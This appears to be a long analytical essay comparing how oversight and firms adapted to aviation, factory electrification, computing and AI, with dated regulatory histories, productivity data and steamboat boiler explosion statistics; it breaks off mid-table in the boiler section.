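# How Fast Oversight Institutions Adapt to a General-Purpose Technology: Evidence from Steam, Electricity and Computing, and What It Implies for AI

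## What counts as an oversight lag, and how to date it

New technologies usually reach their users before anyone is responsible for checking their use. An oversight lag is the number of years between a stated date in a technology's spread and a stated date in the development of its oversight. A common figure for American aviation is 23 years, from the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903 to the Air Commerce Act of 1926. Other equally reasonable dates give lags of under fifteen months or nearly 55 years. So we have to settle which dates to use before we can compare steam, electricity, computing and artificial intelligence (AI).

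### General-purpose technologies and their complements

Economists class steam power, electricity and computing as general-purpose technologies. In *General Purpose Technologies*, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) identified three features that such technologies share. A general-purpose technology is pervasive because it performs a generic function that many industries can use. The steam engine and later the electric motor provided continuous rotary motion, and electronics provides binary logic. The technology also keeps improving, so its price falls and industries that at first had no use for it find one. Finally, it makes invention more productive in the industries that use it, and their inventions make further work on the technology more worthwhile. Jovanovic and Rousseau, who compared electricity with information technology, used the same three features as their test.

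Each feature makes oversight harder. A pervasive technology falls under no single ministry. If it keeps improving, a rule written for an earlier version may no longer fit. And because users invent many of the applications, inspecting the maker's premises will often miss problems. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg remark that nobody used to think of mixing fuel and air in a car engine as "computing", so an inspector of computers in 1960 would have had no reason to look at car engines.

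A complement is something a technology needs before it delivers its full benefit or before people can use it safely. For the electric motor, the complement was a new factory layout, with machines placed where the work required them instead of where belts and shafts could reach. Manufacturers took decades to adopt it. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argue that markets supply complements badly. When the maker of a technology and its users deal only at arm's length, neither side gets the full gain from its own inventions, so both invest "too little, too late". Their argument concerns research and development, but it extends fairly naturally to a trained profession, a safety code or a law, since the benefit of each spreads over many firms and no single firm has much reason to pay for it.

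### Who does the overseeing

Oversight institutions come in three broad kinds. In regulation and inspection, a legislature or agency sets binding requirements and sends officials to check compliance. This takes a majority, a budget and a staff. The sociologist William F. Ogburn pointed out in 1922 that most American state legislatures met only every two years, often briefly, and that the people who need a reform may be only a small part of the public that has to approve it.

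In an audit, someone independent of an organization checks its records or systems against a written standard. Audits can begin early because no parliament has to act first, but they need an agreed standard and enough people trained to apply it. They stay voluntary until a law or an important customer requires them.

Liability law makes whoever caused a harm pay for it, and insurers cover that liability. In one sense liability law has no lag, because the general law of negligence covers a new machine from its first day. But courts adapt that law one case at a time, after somebody has been hurt. Insurers can change their terms each time a policy is renewed, though they need a record of losses before they can price a risk well. A technology can therefore have prompt insurance and late inspection, or the reverse, and a single lag for "oversight" would hide the difference.

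### Cultural lag, Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

The oldest idea behind the question is Ogburn's cultural lag, the delay between a change in material culture (tools, machines, buildings) and the adjustment of the customs, organizations and laws by which people adapt to it. He held that in modern times the material side usually changes first. His main example, as Howard Community College's *Sources of Social Change* retells it, was the factory after the American Civil War, where accidents multiplied while the old law of negligence left injured workers without adequate compensation. According to the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn*, he expected continual technical change to keep opening new lags as old ones closed.

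Many cases in which law or belief changed before machines did would count against Ogburn. He admitted that such cases exist but thought they were the minority. The more damaging objection is that "lag" assumes somebody knows what the proper adjustment was and when it was due. C. Wright Mills, another sociologist, complained in 1959 that the idea disguised judgments as statements about a sequence in time. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of the idea's history, finds that it survived such criticism because it let social scientists take sides while appearing to measure. The objection is sound, but naming the events that start and end the lag answers much of it. Anyone can check "twelve years from the first airline to the first federal act", including a person who thinks the act was a mistake.

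In a 1980 book, David Collingridge gave a reason why even an alert government might be late to regulate a technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, restates his dilemma as a conflict between the conditions for knowledge and the conditions for control. Early on, a technology is still changing and its harms appear only as people deploy it at scale, so regulators know too little to act well. By the time they know enough, the technology is part of economic life and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the car, whose design would have been easy to change in 1908, when nobody could foresee its effect on city air.

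Two kinds of case would count against Collingridge: harms that regulators foresaw and controlled early, and entrenched technologies that they controlled late without great expense or difficulty. Both surely exist, so the dilemma is a tendency whose strength varies with the technology. Collingridge thought people could reduce the dilemma by keeping designs flexible and learning from small mistakes. Much of the later literature leaves this out. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that writers on responsible innovation cite him more often than they engage deeply with his work.

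The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the law can follow, and in most versions that the gap is growing. Margan, in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, reserves the name for an "inordinate and unreasonable" lag, since some lag is normal and even deliberate. A regulator may wait to avoid stifling a young industry, or to see whether the technology survives. Companies can also cause lag on purpose, by growing in a legal gray area until they have too many customers to ban. Margan notes that this strategy is not new but is now called "Travis's law", after Uber's former chief executive Travis Kalanick, who used it extensively. The most important argument for a historical comparison is Margan's claim that industrial technologies took years or decades to penetrate their markets, which gave regulators ample time, whereas digital technologies spread too quickly to do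 so. If lags for recent technologies are not longer than those for old ones, when both are measured between the same kinds of events, then the claim that the gap is growing in years fails. The problem could still be getting worse in a weaker sense, because a ten-year lag allows far more harm when a technology spreads quickly.

Regulatory delay, the time a usable technology waits for permission, is the opposite of oversight lag. For example, the *Detroit News* placed the first American order for a commercial model of the autogiro, a forerunner of the helicopter, on 12 February 1931, and federal officials certified the type on 2 April. If the machine was fit to fly when the newspaper ordered it, the delay was seven weeks. A country can have both problems at once, even in the same industry, and fixing one may worsen the other. A permit system that exists before the first product has no oversight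 lag, but it makes every product wait.

### Start dates and end dates

A lag can start at first commercial use, when someone first sells the technology or a service that depends on it. It can also start at mass use, which needs a stated threshold, such as half of all households, or at the first notorious harm, the accident or scandal that makes a danger public knowledge. The choice depends on the question. Counting from commercial use shows how long customers went without protection, and counting from mass use shows how long most of society did. Counting from the first notorious harm shows how quickly institutions respond to a danger they can see, largely leaving out the ignorance that Collingridge described.

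Any of three events can mark the end of a lag. A first rule is any binding requirement, however narrow. An enforced rule is one that officials back with actual inspections or penalties. A settled regime is a set of rules that stays broadly stable for a decade, so nobody can date one until ten years after it began. Recent technologies are therefore often what statisticians call censored cases, in which the event has not yet happened and only a minimum lag is known.

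### A worked example: aviation in the United States

Aviation is a narrower technology than steam or electricity, since most industries never needed their own airplanes, but its official historians recorded events to the day. *A Historical Perspective*, a history of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American air safety regulator, dates the first powered flight to 17 December 1903. According to the FAA's chronology of civil aviation, President Calvin Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. The gap is 22 years and five months. The usual figure of 23 years comes from subtracting the calendar years. The bigger problem is that the 1903 flight, which lasted twelve seconds and carried no customer, marks an invention, and invention is not one of the three start dates.

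Commercial service began a decade later with what is commonly recognized as the world's first scheduled airline, which flew across Tampa Bay only from 1 January to 31 March 1914 (Provenzo, *St. Petersburg-Tampa Airboat Line*, 1979). Scheduled airmail followed on 15 May 1918 (Smithsonian Magazine, *Marking Airmail's Centennial*, 2018), but the government ran it, first with Army pilots and then with Post Office pilots. The Los Angeles–San Diego Air Line opened the first year-round scheduled passenger service wholly over the US mainland on 1 March 1925.

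The 1926 Act is a doubtful end date too. On 8 June 1911, Connecticut's governor signed a law on registering aircraft and licensing their operators, which the state's Secretary of State enforced. DeLuca, in *Airborne Pioneers*, calls it the world's first aviation law. It preceded the Florida airline by two and a half years, so on those dates the lag is negative. Exhibition flyers were already drawing crowds, however, and counting their shows as commercial use gives a short positive lag instead. The federal government also licensed civilian flyers from February 1918 to July 1919, as a wartime security measure, and then let the scheme lapse.

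The 1926 Act also put few duties on flyers by itself. It told the Secretary of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents. The detailed requirements came with regulations that took effect on 31 December 1926, with a $500 fine for failing to apply for a license. Those who applied in time could fly as before until 1 July 1927, and the end of that grace period is probably the best date for an enforced federal rule. Even then, only aircraft in interstate or foreign commerce needed a federal license, and twenty states still had no aviation law in August 1928.

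A settled regime took longer. The U.S. Congress created an independent Civil Aeronautics Authority on 23 June 1938, in the *Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938*. In 1940 President Roosevelt split it into one agency that enforced safety rules and another that wrote them, investigated accidents and regulated fares (U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, *The Federal Aviation Administration and Its Predecessor Agencies*). This division held for eighteen years, so 1940 passes the ten-year test. A stricter reader might choose 1958, when the Federal Aviation Act put the writing and enforcement of safety rules under one agency. President Eisenhower signed that act on 23 August 1958 (Snider, 2018, *Today in Aviation History*).

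The table shows the lag in years for each pair of dates.

| Start date | Connecticut law, June 1911 | Air Commerce Act, May 1926 | Enforced federal rule, July 1927 | Civil Aeronautics Act, June 1938 | Federal Aviation Act, August 1958 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First flight, December 1903 | 7.5 | 22.4 | 23.5 | 34.5 | 54.7 |
| First scheduled airline, January 1914 | −2.6 | 12.4 | 13.5 | 24.5 | 44.6 |
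| Scheduled airmail, May 1918 | −6.9 | 8.0 | 9.1 | 20.1 | 40.3 |
| Year-round passenger service, March 1925 | −13.7 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 13.3 | 33.5 |

Mass use cannot serve as the start date for the 1926 Act, because it came after the Act. The Aeronautics Branch, the Commerce Department office that carried out the Act, counted 3,659 pilots with active licenses in October 1928, and DeLuca places the public's acceptance of airline travel in the 1930s. Notorious harm is not a much better start date, because *A Historical Perspective* describes fatal accidents in the early years as routine and does not tie the Act to any single crash.

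Disasters do help to date the later laws. A 1931 crash killed the football coach Knute Rockne and brought public calls for stricter federal oversight, and a 1935 crash killed a US senator. The Civil Aeronautics Act followed seven years after the first crash and three years after the second. On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard, and the Federal Aviation Act came less than 26 months later. That is quick for such an established industry, and it counts somewhat against a strong reading of Collingridge, although reorganizing an agency is easier than redesigning an aircraft. But counting from the 1956 collision understates the lag, because the danger was already known from 65 midair collisions in the United States between 1950 and 1955.

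The short lags in the table's bottom row may understate the wait for federal oversight. The FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, a profile of the first federal air regulator, records that businesses with a stake in air transport pushed the government to set safety standards. Industry leaders believed that the airplane could not reach its commercial potential without such standards. If they were right, the lack of federal oversight may be one reason year-round passenger service did not start until 1925. The start date would then depend partly on the end date, and a count from 1925 would be too short. Counting from 1914 avoids this but treats a three-month venture as the birth of an industry. For comparison with other technologies, 13.5 years from first commercial use to an enforced federal rule fits the definitions best. If the count must start with a service that lasted, the lag is 2.3 years.

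## How long firms took to reorganize around electricity, computers and AI

Unlike the first airlines, which had no older operation to replace, a factory owner who bought an electric motor in the 1890s usually already had a steam engine, a building designed around it and workers who knew how to run it. Economic historians have measured how long such owners took to switch to electricity, and economists have done similar work on computers. These studies are the main evidence that a general-purpose technology takes decades to deliver its full benefit. But they cover only firms, so applying their numbers to inspectors, courts and insurers requires a further argument.

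### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

Until late in the nineteenth century, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machinery in most American factories. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine or wheel turned iron or steel "line shafts", usually three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and from there to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the line shafts. The shafts and belts turned from morning until night, even when few machines were in use. When a line shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped. Belts between floors ran through holes in the ceiling, through which fire could spread.

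Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery in 1883. For roughly the next decade, owners who bought a large motor mostly put it where the steam engine had been and used it to turn the same line shafts, belts and pulleys. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way in 1895. Owners knew the faults of shafts and belts, but they considered the motor a worthwhile improvement because it gave them a better power source without changing the rest of the system. One shoe factory in Maine kept this arrangement until 1962.

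In 1891 an engineer named H. C. Spaulding argued for dividing the machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short line shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, was probably the first to do this on a large scale, with 43 motors turning 5,260 feet of shafting. This system, known as group drive, let an owner stop one department while another worked overtime. Buildings began to change too. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company put up a factory in Connecticut with six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very awkward to power with belts. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of a product, so the saving came to less than one percent of total costs.

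The last step, unit drive, gave each machine its own motor and eliminated the shafts. It looked wasteful because each motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load, whereas a group motor only had to meet the average load of its group. Unit drive therefore often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity. In return, owners could place machines in the order work passed through them. With no shafts overhead, cranes could travel anywhere in the plant and daylight could come in through the roof. Workers could carry portable tools to a large workpiece instead of hauling the workpiece to a machine, and a breakdown stopped only one machine.

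In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarized reports from manufacturers, many of whom said they had raised output by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The reports came from enthusiasts at engineering meetings, so they probably overstate what an ordinary factory could expect. Still, the reported gain is many times larger than the saving on coal, and it came more from the new layout than from the cheaper power.

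### Why most factories waited until the 1920s

The table, from figures that Devine collected, sets the spread of electric motors beside two measures of manufacturing productivity.

| Year | Electric motors' share of capacity for driving machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | about 25% | 167 | 59 |
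| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

For twenty years, electric motors spread while output per hour rose slowly and output per unit of capital fell. Then both measures rose sharply. The economic historian Paul David made this pattern famous. In *Computer and Dynamo*, he suggested that an observer in 1900 might have said that dynamos (electric generators) were "everywhere but in the economic statistics".

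*The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) quotes David's main explanation, from a 1990 article, that replacing factories that still worked was unprofitable. The owner of an old mill has already paid for the building, so only its running costs matter in deciding whether to replace it. Suppose the old mill makes a yard of cloth for 90 cents in wages, fuel and materials, and a new electric mill could do it for 80 cents. If building the new mill adds 15 cents a yard, it makes sense to keep the old one, even though nobody starting from nothing would build one like it. Firms therefore switch when old plants wear out or when the industry grows fast enough to need new ones.

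Firms also lacked several complements to the electric motor. Toolmakers still designed their machines for belts. In 1904 some of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their product lines to unit drive, and a 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the machine as only a "trend." Cheap power from outside the factory also arrived late. In 1909 manufacturers generated the electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity themselves, but by 1919 utilities supplied 57 percent. Some utilities tried to speed up adoption. In 1905 Detroit Edison announced that it would lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering and installation for free. The new layouts also required people who could design them. David stressed that each kind of factory in each place raised its own problems, and that the country developed experienced factory architects and electrical engineers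 only by working through those problems.

Motors supplied half of factory drive by 1919, 37 years after Edison's first sales in 1882 but 20 years after 1899, when their share was still under 5 percent. The share of horsepower measures adoption rather than reorganization, because it counts a motor that turns an old line shaft in the same way as a motor built into a lathe. Nobody collected comprehensive figures on unit drive. Devine infers that it became the most common method during the late 1910s and the 1920s, partly from the design of machine tools and the growth of utilities, and partly because engineers were still arguing for group drive in 1926. The inference is reasonable, but it gives only an approximate end date for the reorganization.

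### The productivity surge of 1919 to 1929

The usual measure of the benefit is total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined inputs of labor and capital. In American manufacturing, it grew by less than one percent a year for about three decades and then by more than five percent a year between 1919 and 1929, according to *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003). Manufacturing productivity grew 76 percent over that decade, compared with 22 percent for the private economy as a whole and 14 percent for farming.

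David and Wright found that productivity growth sped up in the 1920s in 13 of 14 major manufacturing industry groups, so the average did not reflect only a boom in a few young industries, such as cars. The exception, transportation equipment, had already grown exceptionally fast in the previous decade. They use the economist Arnold Harberger's distinction between growth like yeast, which is spread across the economy, and growth like mushrooms, which appears in scattered places for unrelated reasons. Harberger had found the mushroom pattern in the United States in the 1970s and 1980s. The 1920s look like yeast, as one would expect if a single technology were changing many industries at once.

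The evidence on capital is more specific to electricity. Unit drive saves capital because it eliminates heavy shafting, permits lighter buildings and keeps materials moving. Capital per unit of output rose in all seventeen industry groups between 1899 and 1909, and in twelve of them over the following decade. In the 1920s it fell in all but two. Industries that electrified more also tended to make larger gains in output per unit of capital, and this correlation strengthened over the decade.

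The labor market also changed in these years. The First World War cut off mass immigration from Europe, which had averaged more than a million people a year, and Congress then kept it from resuming. After 1920, hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher relative to prices than a decade earlier. Employers responded by hiring more selectively and keeping workers longer. David and Wright treat the labor market as a second and largely independent cause, and they think it and electrification strengthened each other. If they are right, the delay before 1919 does not measure how long firms inherently needed to reorganize around electricity. The delay might have been longer with cheap labor and expensive capital, or shorter if wages had risen earlier.

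Records of individual factories would help to separate these causes, but most from this period are lost because the original returns of the Census of Manufactures did not survive. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) instead uses reports that North Carolina's labor department published on the state's manufacturers between 1905 and 1926. One state cannot represent the whole country, however, and the national evidence still comes mainly from comparisons between industries.

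### Computers and the productivity J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". David's work on the dynamo was partly an answer to this puzzle. He pointed out that in 1990 the first memory chips and microprocessors, which he dated to 1969 and 1970, were about as old as Edison's lamp and the first central power stations had been in 1900, so the computer was not late by comparison with electricity.

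Productivity growth did pick up in the mid-1990s, and Pethokoukis credits David with foresight. But whether computers took more or less time than electricity's 37 years depends heavily on the start date. The computer boom came about 25 years after 1970, but more than 40 years after the first commercial computers appeared in the early 1950s. The comparison supports a long delay in both cases, but it does not show whether the delays are getting shorter.

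Researchers later examined whether part of the delay is a measurement error. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, start from the fact that a firm adopting a general-purpose technology has to make intangible investments, which accountants do not record as assets. Such a firm trains staff, writes software for its own use, redesigns jobs and teaches customers to order in a new way. These investments use up working time today and yield more output later, as a new building would, but official statistics largely miss them.

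A hypothetical firm has 100 workers, each of whom produces $100,000 worth of goods a year. In years 2 and 3, ten of them stop making goods and rebuild the firm's ordering system around new computers. For simplicity, the computers are free, and the new system is worth exactly the $2 million in output lost while building it, does not wear out, and returns 15 percent a year.

| Year | Goods sold per year | Intangible assets built per year | Official productivity | Corrected productivity |
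|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.0 million | none | 100 | 100 |
| 2 and 3 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | 90 | 100 |
| 4 onward | $10.3 million | none | 103 | 100 |

In years 2 and 3 the statistician records a ten percent fall in productivity, because the same number of workers make fewer goods. The firm is producing as much as before, but a tenth of its output is a new system of working, which the statistician doesn't count. From year 4 all 100 workers make goods again, and the new system adds $300,000 a year. The statistician now records productivity three percent above its starting level, because the system isn't counted as an input. If it were, measured productivity would be back at its starting level. Official productivity therefore follows a J-shaped curve, falling first and rising later, even though the firm's true efficiency never changes. If a technology did raise efficiency, those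 gains would be added to this pattern.

For a whole economy, the size of the error depends on three quantities. In simplified form:

True growth − measured growth = (m − 1) × s × (growth of investment − growth of the capital stock)

Here s is the share of visible investment, such as spending on software, in total output. The multiplier m is the total value that firms create for each dollar of visible investment. If m is 1, there is no hidden value and no error in measured productivity growth. Suppose m is 10, software spending is two percent of output, and that spending grows by 12 percent a year while the capital stock grows by 8 percent. Official figures then understate productivity growth by 9 × 0.02 × 0.04, or about 0.7 percentage points a year. The error disappears when investment growth slows to the growth rate of the capital stock, and if it slows further, the official figures overstate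 productivity growth.

The multiplier is hard to estimate because nobody observes intangible assets directly, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from stock market values. If investors value a company at several dollars more for each extra dollar of research spending on its books, they are presumably paying for something the books leave out. The 2018 version put the multiplier for research and development at roughly two to three dollars. For computers, it used an earlier estimate of nearly twelve dollars, with a standard error of about four. It found that official growth figures were barely distorted by research spending, which had grown steadily for decades, but were heavily distorted by software spending, which kept accelerating. By the end of 2016, computer hardware had reached the phase in which official figures overstate growth, while software was still in the phase in which they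 understate it.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimate that productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent above the official level, after adjusting for intangibles related to computer hardware and software. This gap built up over decades, so it is not an annual rate, and it does not measure the total benefit of computers. The estimate also depends on how well share prices measure intangible assets. Investors may value a software company highly because it has little competition, in which case part of the measured "intangible capital" is market power. The framework assumes competitive firms and efficient markets, so it has no good way to separate the two.

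The J-curve does not explain the slowdown in American productivity growth after 2004, either, according to the 2018 calculations. Growth slowed somewhat more in the adjusted series than in the official one. Hidden investment was already large in the late 1990s, so adding it back raises the figures for those years too. This result assumes a constant multiplier. If firms needed more hidden investment per dollar in recent years, the adjustment would explain more of the slowdown.

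The unfinished software curve is the most interesting result for dating lags. Firms had still not finished reorganizing around computers at the end of 2016. Counting from David's start date of 1970, the computer is therefore a censored case, with a lag of at least 46 years.

### AI: trying a tool and rebuilding the work

Brynjolfsson and colleagues developed the J-curve with AI in mind, and in 2018 they asked whether hidden AI investment could already be holding down the growth figures. American output grew by 2.72 percent a year from 2000 to 2007 and by 2.17 percent a year from 2010 to 2017. In an economy of $19.5 trillion, that difference is about $107 billion a year. Companies' visible investment in AI was between $26 billion and $39 billion in 2016, so hidden investment would have had to be 2.7 to 4.1 times as large to account for the whole gap. Given the estimate of nearly twelve dollars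 for computers, they thought this "not implausible" for 2017, but they did not think the same of earlier years, when AI spending was far lower.

The calculation shows only that the idea could work. It also predates the chatbots that brought AI to the general public, and AI spending has since grown far beyond those sums. In January 2023, Pethokoukis adapted Solow's remark to say that AI was everywhere but in the productivity statistics, "at least so far". ChatGPT had then been public for two months, and no theory in this field predicts a visible effect that soon.

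The history of electricity suggests that measures of AI adoption should distinguish using the technology from reorganizing work around it. An employee who asks a chatbot to draft a letter has changed one step in an otherwise familiar job, which resembles using an electric motor to turn a factory's old line shaft. An insurance company that lets AI systems take a claim from the first phone call to the payment has to redesign jobs, records, approvals and the handling of mistakes, which is closer to building a new factory. A survey that asks only whether people or firms "use AI" counts both as adopters. Even electric horsepower, a much better measure than a yes-or-no question, grew faster than factories changed their layouts.

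On the first kind of use, AI is well ahead of electricity at the same age. In late 1886, four years after Edison's first sales, about 250 industrial motors of the leading make were running in American cities. By 1889 electric motors accounted for a little over 15,000 of the 5.8 million horsepower in manufacturing, or about a quarter of one percent. According to David, only 3 percent of homes had electric light by the turn of the century, some twenty years after Edison's lamp. ChatGPT turned four in November 2026, and anyone with a phone has been able to try it or one of its rivals. But AI spread this fast mostly because the phones, computers and networks were already there, so its speed is little guide to how quickly firms will reorganize their work.

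Some of the old causes of delay apply only weakly to AI. Few firms have to tear down a building to adopt it, and they can buy computing power from outside suppliers from the first day, whereas factories waited decades for cheap power from utilities. AI systems can also write some of the software that a reorganization requires. But firms still have records, contracts and job descriptions designed for people, much as lathes had pulleys designed for belts. They also need managers who know from experience which tasks to hand over and how to check the results. Alexander Kleiner, a roboticist who left academia for the vacuum cleaner maker iRobot in 2014, recalled how hard it was to build robots for millions of different homes after years of research in a handful of test settings. My guess is that the lag will be shorter than electricity's, but the historical evidence supports no more than a guess.

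The J-curve can distinguish the two kinds of use. A firm that only gives its staff a chatbot diverts little effort, so its measured productivity should hold steady or rise slightly at once. A firm that is reorganizing should have lower measured productivity than similar firms for a while and higher productivity afterwards, and investors should value it above its recorded assets in the meantime. Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose a related test using firm-level data, in which a technology does not yet qualify as general-purpose if investment in it does not generate sizable intangible assets. A drop in productivity alone would be weak evidence of reorganization, since a failed project also lowers output. Researchers would have to track firms until productivity recovers and account for the likelihood that well-run firms adopt first.

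### From firms to oversight

Oversight may lag even longer than reorganization. Manufacturers who rearranged their factories kept the extra output, yet most still waited until the 1920s. By contrast, few of the workers, neighbors and customers who benefit from a competent inspectorate gain enough to campaign for one, and companies that would bear the cost of a rule have good reason to resist it. Inspectors also need the same scarce knowledge as the factory architects and engineers David described, and private firms can usually outbid a government for people who have it.

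However, a rule can bind everyone on one date. Thousands of owners spent much of electricity's 37 years waiting for old plants to wear out. A legislature has to decide only once, so the slow curve of factory electrification is a poor model for a first rule. It is a better model for enforcing the rule, because inspectors have to reach every site and owners have to alter what the inspectors find. If lawmakers exempt existing equipment to spare its owners the expense, the rule will spread only as fast as new equipment does, repeating the lag David described.

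A new technology can also cause harm before firms reorganize around it. A badly insulated wire can start a fire on the day it is installed, whether it feeds one large motor or forty small ones. Devine reports that many manufacturers got lower fire insurance premiums after installing group drive, since they no longer needed holes in floors and walls for belts and shafts. His source is an 1898 publication by Westinghouse, which sold motors and had reason to advertise the discount. Even so, it suggests that some insurers had adjusted their prices two decades before the productivity surge. But a discount for closing up holes is not a check on the wiring, which had its own safety rules and history.

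A change in oversight can also come first and help firms reorganize. David and Wright find that factory electrification gained real momentum after 1914 to 1917, when the rates charged by state-regulated utilities fell substantially in real terms. They credit this partly to political changes that let utilities largely escape regulation by towns and cities, which made large regional networks easier to finance. On their account, the new arrangement was one of the complements that factory electrification had lacked. Adding an oversight lag to the organizational lag would then count some of the same years twice.

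Productivity data measure how long firms took to reorganize, but they cannot by themselves show when oversight adapted. The J-curve estimates, for example, infer hidden investment from the share prices of individual companies, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that this method misses intangible assets built for a whole industry or economy, perhaps by governments. A trained inspectorate or an agreed safety code is such an asset. Two countries could have identical productivity figures from 1880 to 1930 even if one began inspecting electrical installations in 1890 and the other in 1925. Comparing their oversight would require the dates of their laws, the number of inspectors they employed and, if records exist, the number of accidents.

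## Accident statistics before and after regulation: steam boilers

Records survive of the laws, inspections and accidents involving steamboats on the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries. Congress passed laws in 1838 and 1852 to prevent steamboat boiler explosions, and economists have compared explosion rates before and after each law. Neither law covered factory boilers. A private insurer began inspecting those in 1866, and Massachusetts adopted construction rules for them only around 1907.

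A steamboat boiler was a long iron cylinder with a fire at one end and hot flues running through the water inside. If the water sank below the flues, the heat weakened the exposed metal. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) explain in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* that most explosions happened at or near a dock because the water ran low there. Engineers kept up steam while passengers boarded, but the pump that supplied water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did.

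### Fourteen years of bills and experiments

White (2019), in *Blood and Steam*, traces commercial steam on these rivers to the *New Orleans*, which arrived from Pittsburgh in January 1812 and made regular trips between New Orleans and Natchez. The first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat happened on 9 June 1816, during the *Washington*'s trial run near Marietta, Ohio, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. The next year a panel in Philadelphia recommended boiler tests and a locked safety valve, but the state legislature ignored its advice. Alabama passed an inspection law in January 1826, and several states followed. These laws did little because most boats crossed state lines. Mashaw (2008), in *Administration and "The Democracy"*, cites an 1847 ruling that Louisiana's rules did not bind a boat running between New Orleans and Pittsburgh.

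An explosion aboard the *Aetna* in New York Harbor killed 13 people in 1824 and prompted the first federal bill on steamboat safety, which failed that session. In February 1830 the *Helen McGregor* blew up at Memphis, killing about 60, and the House asked the Treasury Secretary to investigate. In 1832 a House committee drafted a bill to require pressure tests every three months, but the committee's report expressed doubt that Congress knew enough to specify how to build a steamboat. That bill also failed. President Andrew Jackson asked for a law in 1833, but the Senate voted down the resulting bill.

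The committee had some reason for doubt, because nobody could say with confidence why boilers exploded. Some engineers believed overheated water split into hydrogen and oxygen, which then ignited. Others thought water pumped into a red-hot boiler flashed into steam and burst it. The Treasury gave the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, about $1,500 to investigate the cause. This was probably the first federal grant for scientific research.

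Between 1831 and 1836 a team under the scientist Alexander Dallas Bache tested these theories one at a time. They watched the water through the walls of a small glass boiler and found that adding water to an overheated boiler lowered the pressure, and that adding more lowered it further. They burst boilers in a quarry outside the city by raising the pressure slowly, although western boatmen believed that only a sudden surge could do it. They also ruled out the hydrogen theory. A second group measured how much strength iron and copper lost when hot. The Institute sent Congress its report with a draft bill that set a minimum thickness for boiler plate and required tests at three times the working pressure.

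Congress passed no law until several boats had exploded in the spring of 1838. The *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* became law on 7 July. The most famous of the boats was the *Moselle*, which blew up near Cincinnati on 25 April. White puts the deaths at 81, and Langlois and colleagues put them at 151, which suggests that death counts from this period may be unreliable.

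### A weak law and a strong one

The 1838 Act left out nearly all of the Institute's technical advice. Federal judges appointed inspectors, who had to certify every six months whether a boat's boilers were "sound and fit for use", but the law specified no test. The boat's owner paid the inspector five dollars a visit, so captains could choose a lenient inspector, and strict ones lost business. The Act relied more on punishment after accidents. Crew members whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labor for manslaughter, and in a civil suit the explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could prove otherwise.

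Few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing. The Commissioner of Patents, whom the Senate had asked to investigate, reported in 1848 that federal prosecutors had brought only 18 cases in ten years. Nine ended in convictions, and six of the nine penalties were later reduced or canceled.

The U.S. Congress replaced this system for passenger boats in the Act of 30 August 1852. Inspectors now had to give every boiler a yearly hydrostatic test, filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times the working level. A weak boiler would leak or split in the test instead of exploding under steam. The Act capped the working pressure of a standard new boiler at 110 pounds per square inch and required a supply of feed water whether or not the boat was moving. Inspectors received fixed salaries, and they also licensed engineers and pilots and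 could revoke the licenses. A board of nine supervising inspectors wrote further rules and heard appeals.

The law took effect on 1 January 1853. Mashaw reports that by March inspectors at Cincinnati had suspended the licenses of pilots who failed to sound their bells and whistles regularly in fog. The service inspected 1,122 steamers in 1856.

### Was the old system failing?

In 1966, the historian John G. Burke argued that the country had trusted boat owners' self-interest to protect the public, and that some 3,270 deaths between 1816 and 1848 had proved that trust mistaken. In his account, public anger and the work of scientists then overcame a general hostility to federal control. Mashaw finds Burke's evidence for constitutional resistance rather weak, since hardly anyone in Congress questioned its power to pass either law.

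Langlois and colleagues challenge the claim that the old system was failing. Travel on the western rivers grew about fortyfold between 1825 and 1852, so deaths could rise without individual trips becoming more dangerous. They divided explosions and deaths by person-miles, the miles traveled by all passengers and crew. The table shows averages of their yearly rates. The totals come from multiplying each year's rate by that year's traffic, and the last column shows explosions divided by fleet size, which they also report.

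| Years | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles | Explosions a year per 10,000 tons of boats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1833–37 | 45 | 437 | 22.5 | 221 | 1.7 |
| 1839–43 | 39 | 316 | 10.1 | 83 | 0.9 |
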